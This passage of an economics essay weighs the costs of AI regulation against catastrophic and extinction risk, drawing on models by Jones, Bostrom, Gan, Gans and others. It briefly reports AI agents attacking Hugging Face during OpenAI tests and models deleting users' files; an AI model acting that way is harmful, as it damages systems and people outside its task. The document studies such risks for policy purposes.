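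Work on making AI safe can overlap a great deal with work on making it useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into useful assistants, came partly from researchers working on safety. Similarly, a test that catches a model deleting a user's files helps the developer's sales as well as the public. No law required the research on human feedback, so it doesn't confirm the Porter hypothesis.

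Regulation could also build trust. People fly in aircraft and put money in banks without inspecting either, because they assume that somebody else has. Careful customers may put off using AI if they can't tell which systems are reliable, and credible inspections could lead them to adopt it sooner. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation.

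However, 66 percent of the same people already used AI regularly, so many of them use it without trusting it. The argument from trust seems weak for chatbots and office work, where a mistake usually does little harm. It is more convincing for hospitals, banks and power companies, which are responsible for an AI system's mistakes and may prefer to wait for an approved product.

### AI that does the paperwork

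AI may also reduce the cost of regulating it. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, point out that much compliance work is done on a computer. AI agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and track changes in the law. As AI improves, the same rule should get cheaper to follow.

One proposal is to write an "automatability trigger" into the law, which would keep a rule from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work. For example, a law might penalise the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this ability now requires expensive human experts. The law would take effect one month after the government found that an automated test was available to every company for at most 10,000 dollars per model, with error rates of at most 1 percent.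 This would protect small developers better than a compute threshold does, because it limits the cost of compliance directly.

The danger is that a model able to help make a pathogen appears before the cheap test does. O'Keefe and Frazier admit this, and say the value of a trigger depends on whether legislators are more afraid of acting too early or too late. A trigger seems poorly suited to catastrophic risks, since the cost of a test has no connection with how soon the danger arrives. It looks like a good idea for rules about hiring software or customer data, where a year's delay does limited harm.

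Automation also can't reduce the productivity lost to mandatory waiting periods, for example if a law makes a developer hold back a model for six months.

### How much of this applies to frontier developers?

Most of the evidence comes from laws that covered a large part of the economy. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation with European customers, and the French rules apply to every firm above a fairly modest size. A law like California's SB 53 covers only a handful of companies. We can therefore learn little about the cost of such a law from the studies of data storage, profits and app exits, though they are a good guide to the cost of rules that affect everyone who uses AI.

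A rule about how employers or banks use AI applies to tens of thousands of businesses, many of them small, while a rule about frontier models applies to perhaps 15. Regulating models would therefore take much less compliance work. This is a difficulty for critics such as Wang and colleagues, who would rather regulate uses, though there may be better reasons to do so.

The French result partly applies to AI. A developer might train a model with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP to stay outside California's law, much as a French firm stops at 49 employees. But an AI company with 450 million dollars in revenue is unlikely to stop growing to avoid the heavier duties that start at 500 million, because it has much more to gain from growth than a typical French firm. The app study raises more concern about new companies, but training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so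 compliance would rarely keep a newcomer out.

Delay is the one cost of regulation that could be large, because a frontier developer's models reach millions of workers. In the example where AI adds 0.5 points a year for ten years, a rule that made every new model arrive one month later would cost one-twelfth as much as a one-year delay, or about 0.4 percent of one year's output. That is 125 billion dollars spread over ten years. Reporting costs of 815,500 dollars for each of 15 companies would total about 12 million dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of the delay's annual cost.

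The figure of 125 billion is probably too high, because most companies are still learning to use the models they already have. Few offices would have worked differently in 2026 if each model had come out a month later. A developer can also run many of the tests while preparing a model for release, which would make the delay much shorter than a month.

A rule about the use of new models inside AI companies could cost much more because, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, it can also slow the development of every later model. If a longer, compulsory wait slowed progress by a fifth, and AI's contribution to the economy slowed in proportion, AI would raise output after ten years by 4 percent instead of 5, a difference of about 300 billion dollars a year at today's prices. The real loss would be smaller because adoption is slow. But a rule meant to slow frontier AI development can't avoid this cost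 entirely, because the slowdown that makes the rule useful also causes any loss of output.

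## When is safety worth the lost output?

Whether slowing frontier AI is worthwhile depends on how much harm it would prevent as well as how much output would be lost. AI companies don't pay for all the harm they might do to others, so a release that is profitable for them may leave everyone else worse off. Some kinds of harm are also permanent, unlike the loss from a year of slow growth, which a country can make up later.

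### Harm that companies do not pay for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to earn 1 billion dollars by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of doing 500 billion dollars of damage, perhaps by helping criminals shut down power grids. The expected damage is 5 billion dollars, so the release makes the world 4 billion worse off in expectation. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. But if this company is worth only 50 billion dollars, it can't pay more than that. Its expected bill is therefore only 0.5 billion, and the company still expects to profit from the release.

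*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) identifies two problems with taxing AI, one of which is this kind of limited liability. A regulator could instead charge for the expected damage before release, but it would have to know the chance of harm, which experts disagree about enormously. The right tax also depends on the developer's beliefs, and the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, presumably because a company that already seems worried needs a smaller tax to make it careful.

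Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend testing combined with regulatory approval. In their model, a developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the side effects. The developer first releases the system to a small group, and the regulator then decides whether everyone may use it. The developer may still build something more novel than society would want, but this process catches many of the bad cases that a tax would miss.

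The weak point in the main version of the model is its assumption that a test is equally informative whatever its size. That is reasonable for a harm that a small trial can reveal, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, but a trial with a thousand users won't show whether a hundred million users would polarise an election. Tests can also do harm, as OpenAI's did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

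Extinction is the extreme case of limited liability, because nobody would be left to sue the developer. The developer's executives would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but not enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

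### How much extinction risk is a richer world worth?

People often accept a small risk of death for money, for example by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Weighing extinction against income may seem monstrous, but it is a similar trade. In American estimates, preventing one death is worth around $10 million, which means people will typically give up about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

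In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides that figure by the 40 more years a 40-year-old might live, which makes each year worth about 250,000 dollars. Consumption per person in the United States is about 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years' consumption, which Jones rounds to six.

We also need to know how much people gain from being richer. One common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If we count a year of life at today's consumption as 6 and death as 0, a year with consumption higher by a fraction x is worth 6 + ln(1 + x). Suppose AI brings that gain permanently, but with a one-off risk of extinction p. The gamble breaks even when

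(1 − p) × (6 + ln(1 + x)) = 6

so the highest acceptable risk is

p = ln(1 + x) / (6 + ln(1 + x))

For a gain of 5 percent, this is 0.049/6.049, or about 0.8 percent. For a doubling, it is 0.693/6.693, or about 10 percent.

Logarithmic utility probably exaggerates how much rich people gain from getting richer. Under it, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption. Economists often assume that it is worth only a quarter or an eighth as much. The same calculation then gives these limits on the risk:

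| Permanent gain in consumption | Extra dollar worth half as much after a doubling | A quarter as much | An eighth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Doubling | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14% | 7.7% |

The assumption hardly matters for a gain of 5 percent, but it matters a great deal if AI makes everyone extremely rich. Under the assumptions in the last two columns, consumption alone can improve life only up to a ceiling, and Americans are already most of the way there. Poorer people are further from it. Under the middle assumption, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a 17 percent risk to double it, compared with 7.7 percent for the average American. So the people whose governments are deciding how fast to develop AI are among those with the least to gain from developing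 it quickly.

Jones's fuller model includes the growth we would have without AI. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, but only 4.9 or 1.9 percent under the two more cautious assumptions. The last two figures are lower than the table's figures for an unlimited gain because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

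Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra money does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that life expectancy doubled to 200 years, the limits would rise to 57, 29 and 26.5 percent. Extra years don't lose value as extra dollars do, since a rich person enjoys a year of life at least as much as a poor one. With the 5 percent gain in consumption, adding just four years to the 40 that a person has left raises the acceptable risk from 0.8 to 9.8 percent.

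Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people are given more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, giving future people more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

That result shows the calculation's main limitation, which is that it compares using AI with never using it. Someone who cares about people living in a thousand years should hardly mind a ten-year delay in getting the longer lives if the delay makes extinction less likely. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until further safety work stops reducing the risk, and only then make the comparison. He also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

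### What a rule would have to achieve

Few proposed rules would give up AI for good, so the useful question is how much a particular rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The rough costs of four kinds of rule worked out earlier were for the United States. Dividing each by 340 million Americans, and then by 10 million dollars a life, gives the answer:

| Rule | Cost over ten years | Cost per American | Fall in extinction risk that would justify it |
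|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from 15 developers | $120 million | $0.35 | 1 in 28 million |
| Extra testing and security, at $100 million a year for each developer | $15 billion | $44 | 1 in 230,000 |
| Every new model one month late | $125 billion | $370 | 1 in 27,000 |
| All of AI's gains one year late | $1.5 trillion | $4,400 | 1 in 2,300 |

Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone should accept a one-year delay if it lowers that risk to about 0.95 percent. This calculation is biased against regulation because it leaves out every harm short of extinction.

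But a low cost doesn't show that a rule works. Requiring a report that nobody reads doesn't reduce the risk, and a rule that drives AI development to a more careless country could increase it. With thresholds as low as 1 in 28 million, an official could justify almost any paperwork by imagining a tiny effect on human survival, so supporters of a rule still have to explain how it would reduce the risk. The table also omits the people whom AI would have saved during the delay, and their deaths are the strongest argument against waiting.

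### Learning by waiting

Even with no risk of extinction, it can make sense to go slowly when a technology is hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might find it impossible to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students.

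In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that AI is dangerous. Suppose that chance starts at 20 percent, and that dangerous AI would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. The chance falls to 8.4 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 3.3 percent after twenty. Society should therefore adopt AI first where it could do least damage, and extend it faster as the chance falls.

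A numerical example shows what a single sector should do. The sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with AI. After a disaster, AI would do 220 of damage a year in the sector, and there is an even chance that the sector couldn't go back to the old technology. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year and AI by 2 percent, and people discount the future at 5 percent a year.

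- A stuck sector would lose its old output, worth 100/(0.05 − 0.01) = 2,500 in today's terms.
- It would also suffer a net harm of 110 a year, which grows as AI improves and is worth 110/(0.05 − 0.02) = 3,667.
- With an even chance of being stuck, the expected loss from a disaster is half the total, or about 3,083.

Switching a year earlier gains 10, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster in that year is below 10/3,083, or 0.32 percent.

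If AI improves by 4 percent a year, the net harm is worth 110/(0.05 − 0.04) = 11,000, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.15 percent. In the paper's model, faster progress can therefore be a reason to adopt AI more slowly if its power to do harm grows along with its usefulness. The effect can be small, because a technology that improves faster also gains a larger advantage over the old one. With the 20 percent worry from before, the sector should switch after about twelve years if AI improves slowly, and almost a year later if it improves fast.

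Companies would switch to AI too early, since they bear only part of the damage, and they might start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, governments could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

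The model's weakness is that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise a potential misuse before it is widespread.

### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reverses that assumption and arrives at nearly the opposite advice. His model has two periods, and a harm shows up only if people use AI. The more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm in time for the second.

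Suppose AI is worth 1 in each period, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 4. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. But using it fully in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful, and people would continue only if it is harmless. There is a 65 percent chance of that, and the second period's benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today. This adds 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, which raises the total expected value to 0.185, so the experiment is worthwhile.

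Everything depends on whether they really can stop. The best level of use in the first period, with the same values, is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use |
| 20% | Full use | 69% |
| 35% | Full use | None |
| 40% | None | None |

(With reversible use, the break-even chance is 39 percent. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this formula needs a plus, but the proof contains the right expression.)

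Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, since nobody could have learned in a laboratory how smartphones would affect teenagers. But people don't need to put AI in every school to find out whether it harms students. If a trial in a tenth of schools would reveal most problems, there is little reason to rush AI into the rest.

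Each model is plausible for different harms. A laboratory can test whether an AI model can write malware or help design a pathogen, so it is sensible to wait for the results. The effects on wages or teaching appear only in use. Governments can usually reverse a bad policy in those areas, though slowly, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

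*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator about the dangers. It is also more eager than society to scale up, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

The regulator first works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given only what it knows now. It makes that path a legal maximum for the company and revises the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best possible guarantee, which is that society does at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology itself, however the company learns and however strong its bias.

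If the company goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason, perhaps a worrying result in its own tests. Since the company is more eager than society to move fast, a worry big enough to slow it is more than enough to justify slowing down. A tax doesn't offer the same guarantee, because its effect depends on what the company privately knows and wants.

In practice, the regulator would need a reliable measure of how far the technology has advanced, and the arguments over training compute and perplexity show how hard that is to find. It would also have to know what society wants and be able to stop any company that broke the limit. The proof covers only one company and one regulator, so it doesn't account for a rival country. The limit protects against the worst case, so a regulator that could guess fairly well what the company knows might do better on average with another rule.

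### What would customers give up for a guarantee?

The economist Li Gan considers the 18 months in which AI might go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late.

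Without any safety research, the danger from just operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If a company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17 months, which is within the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

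Gan's main policy is to do only safety research for a year, then develop AI at the usual pace while still devoting all spare compute to safety. The policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

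The five-year loss is only 13 percent because later models are so much better, and run on so many more chips, that most of the value comes near the end. Customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months, and it is very hard to imagine a company or a government surviving that. Starting with 7.5 months of safety research instead would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, but would still take away about half of the services in the first two years. It would also leave an 8 percent risk, and it works only if safety research is fully as productive as assumed.

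The 75 percent is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many people will find it far too high. But the policy would still be justified if the risk at full speed were only 5 percent. The same proportional improvement would leave a risk of about 0.3 percent, a reduction of 4.7 percentage points. Suppose AI services were worth 20,000 dollars a year to each person, half of the average American's consumption. Losing 13 percent of them over five years would cost each person 13,000 dollars. At 10 million dollars a life, a reduction of 0.13 percentage points would be enough to justify that cost.

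The productivity of safety research matters much more, but it has not been measured. If the research achieves nothing, a pause only gives today's models more time to do damage. Gan also assumes that the company obeys and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. The second assumption is very unlikely to hold.

### The people who would die waiting

The best argument against long delays comes from Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk a serious subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. Superintelligence might cure ageing and other diseases, so people who die while we wait could lose far more than a few years of life.

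His first calculation covers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a risk p of extinction, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means p is below 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

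This compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His answers are much less reckless:

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
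| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions and thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone should want to delay it by two or three years if safety research halves the risk each year. That is longer than almost any delay the AI companies have proposed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is understandable given the 97 percent figure, but it doesn't fit Bostrom's waiting times well.

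Bostrom's waits are too short because he assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 percent of the world's population. The true rate is lower than his because most people are young and will die decades from now. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a year of research that cuts that risk by a tenth saves 2 percent of humanity on average. Under Bostrom's assumption, there is little reason to wait, because the year's delay also loses 2 percent of humanity (2.5 percent of the 80 percent who would have survived the launch). At the real death rate, it loses about 0.6 percent. With that rate, his model's best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or perhaps 9 if we allow for today's population getting older.

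Another reply is that AI well short of superintelligence may bring many of the medical benefits, and Bostrom agrees that if death rates fell for any reason, it would be worth waiting longer. People also care about more than how long they live themselves. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom accepted this, but noted that many people also want their parents to live.

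His choice to count only people alive now makes the biggest difference. He deliberately adopts this as one perspective among several, and in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be right for someone who gives equal weight to all future generations. Most voters are probably somewhere in between. They care about their grandchildren, but few would give up their own lives to make people thousands of years from now slightly safer.

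### Should a pause come early or late?

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to be most productive during the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study.

Gan finds that an early pause is usually better. In his scenario, a year spent mostly on safety at the start of the 18 months cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. A later pause is better only if both better models make safety research more productive and earlier findings go out of date. If the productivity of safety research triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is about month nine. Even then, waiting reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points more than starting at once.

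Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to keep a very capable model without releasing it. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, holding the model back only loses time. Gan assumes that a model can do harm as soon as it is running, so a late pause would expose researchers to the most dangerous model so far. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 support Gan, since they involved models that companies were still testing. An early pause is also more practical, because stopping is harder for a company that has nearly finished a hugely valuable product.

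### Nobody knows the risk

All these calculations use guessed probabilities. Jones describes his annual risks as "completely made up" and shows that the results depend heavily on them. With logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, a risk of 1 percent a year makes it right to run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times as high. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is right to switch AI off immediately, and no survey of experts is precise enough to distinguish between the two risks.

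This is a good reason to distrust anyone who derives an exact date for superintelligence from a model. It is a weaker argument against regulation, because nobody can show that the risk is close to zero either, and forecasts of AI's economic benefits differ by a factor of fifty. Cheap rules can be justified without a precise estimate of the risk. A government that puts it somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent can still conclude that extra testing at 44 dollars per person is worthwhile if it would probably remove 1/200 of the risk, since even at 0.1 percent that is a reduction of 1 in 200,000. The case for a one-year delay depends more on the estimate. To be worthwhile, a delay has to remove only about 1/460 of the risk if the risk is 20 percent, but 44 percent of it if the risk is 0.1 percent.

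Better evidence can also shorten a delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, regular safety tests cut the average wait before launch from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers stop waiting once a system has passed enough of them. In another, the tests lengthen the wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch. Such tests are worthwhile only if someone is willing to act on a bad result.

### Rules that never lift

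Estimates of the output lost to a delay assume that the delay will end. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", and the history of nuclear power shows that his worry is reasonable. Officials have the same lopsided incentives as the ethics boards that delayed vaccine trials, so they tend to keep restrictions in place.

If AI would have doubled everyone's consumption, then with logarithmic utility, giving it up forever is as bad as a 10 percent risk of extinction. A one-year pause with a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent is therefore worth it only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 0.5 percentage points. A reduction of only 0.04 points would make up for the year of lost output alone. On these numbers, the chance that the pause becomes permanent is about twelve times as bad as the lost year of output. If AI would also have lengthened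 lives, that chance would be far worse.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Compliance work might crowd out real safety research. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more suddenly and dangerously once it ended. He prefers that the leading company pause and use its lead to work on safety, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

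Careful drafting can reduce these dangers. A law can expire unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep it have to argue for it. Officials do sometimes relax rules when the feared accidents don't happen, as they did with the American guidelines on recombinant DNA. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology advances in a finite number of steps, their speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon for a better one, whatever has happened so far. That removes one cause of bad rules, but it doesn't help with a regulator who cares more about avoiding blame than about the public.

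### If AI can't cause extinction

Most of the economic case for regulation would remain even if AI posed no risk of extinction, because the arguments of Acemoglu and Lensman, Guerreiro and colleagues, and Gans require only ordinary harms that fall on other people. But the balance of costs and benefits would change a great deal.

Suppose that without new rules there is a 5 percent chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that does 500 billion dollars of damage. The expected loss is 25 billion a year. Extra testing and security at 1.5 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing 6 percent of that loss, which seems quite achievable. Delaying every model by a month costs about 12.5 billion a year, so the delay would have to prevent half the loss. If the chance of an attack is only 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 5 billion a year. Testing would then have to prevent 30 percent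 of it, and the delay would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every attack.

Even a government that is sure AI can't cause extinction should therefore want developers to test their models, protect the weights, report accidents and carry insurance for damage they couldn't otherwise pay for. It should keep AI out of the few uses where a mistake would do great harm and be hard to reverse. For other uses, Gans's advice to try AI, watch what happens and stop if it goes badly becomes more attractive. Slowing all frontier AI development by a year would be much harder to justify, unless the expected harm from AI ran to hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the delay prevented a large part of it.
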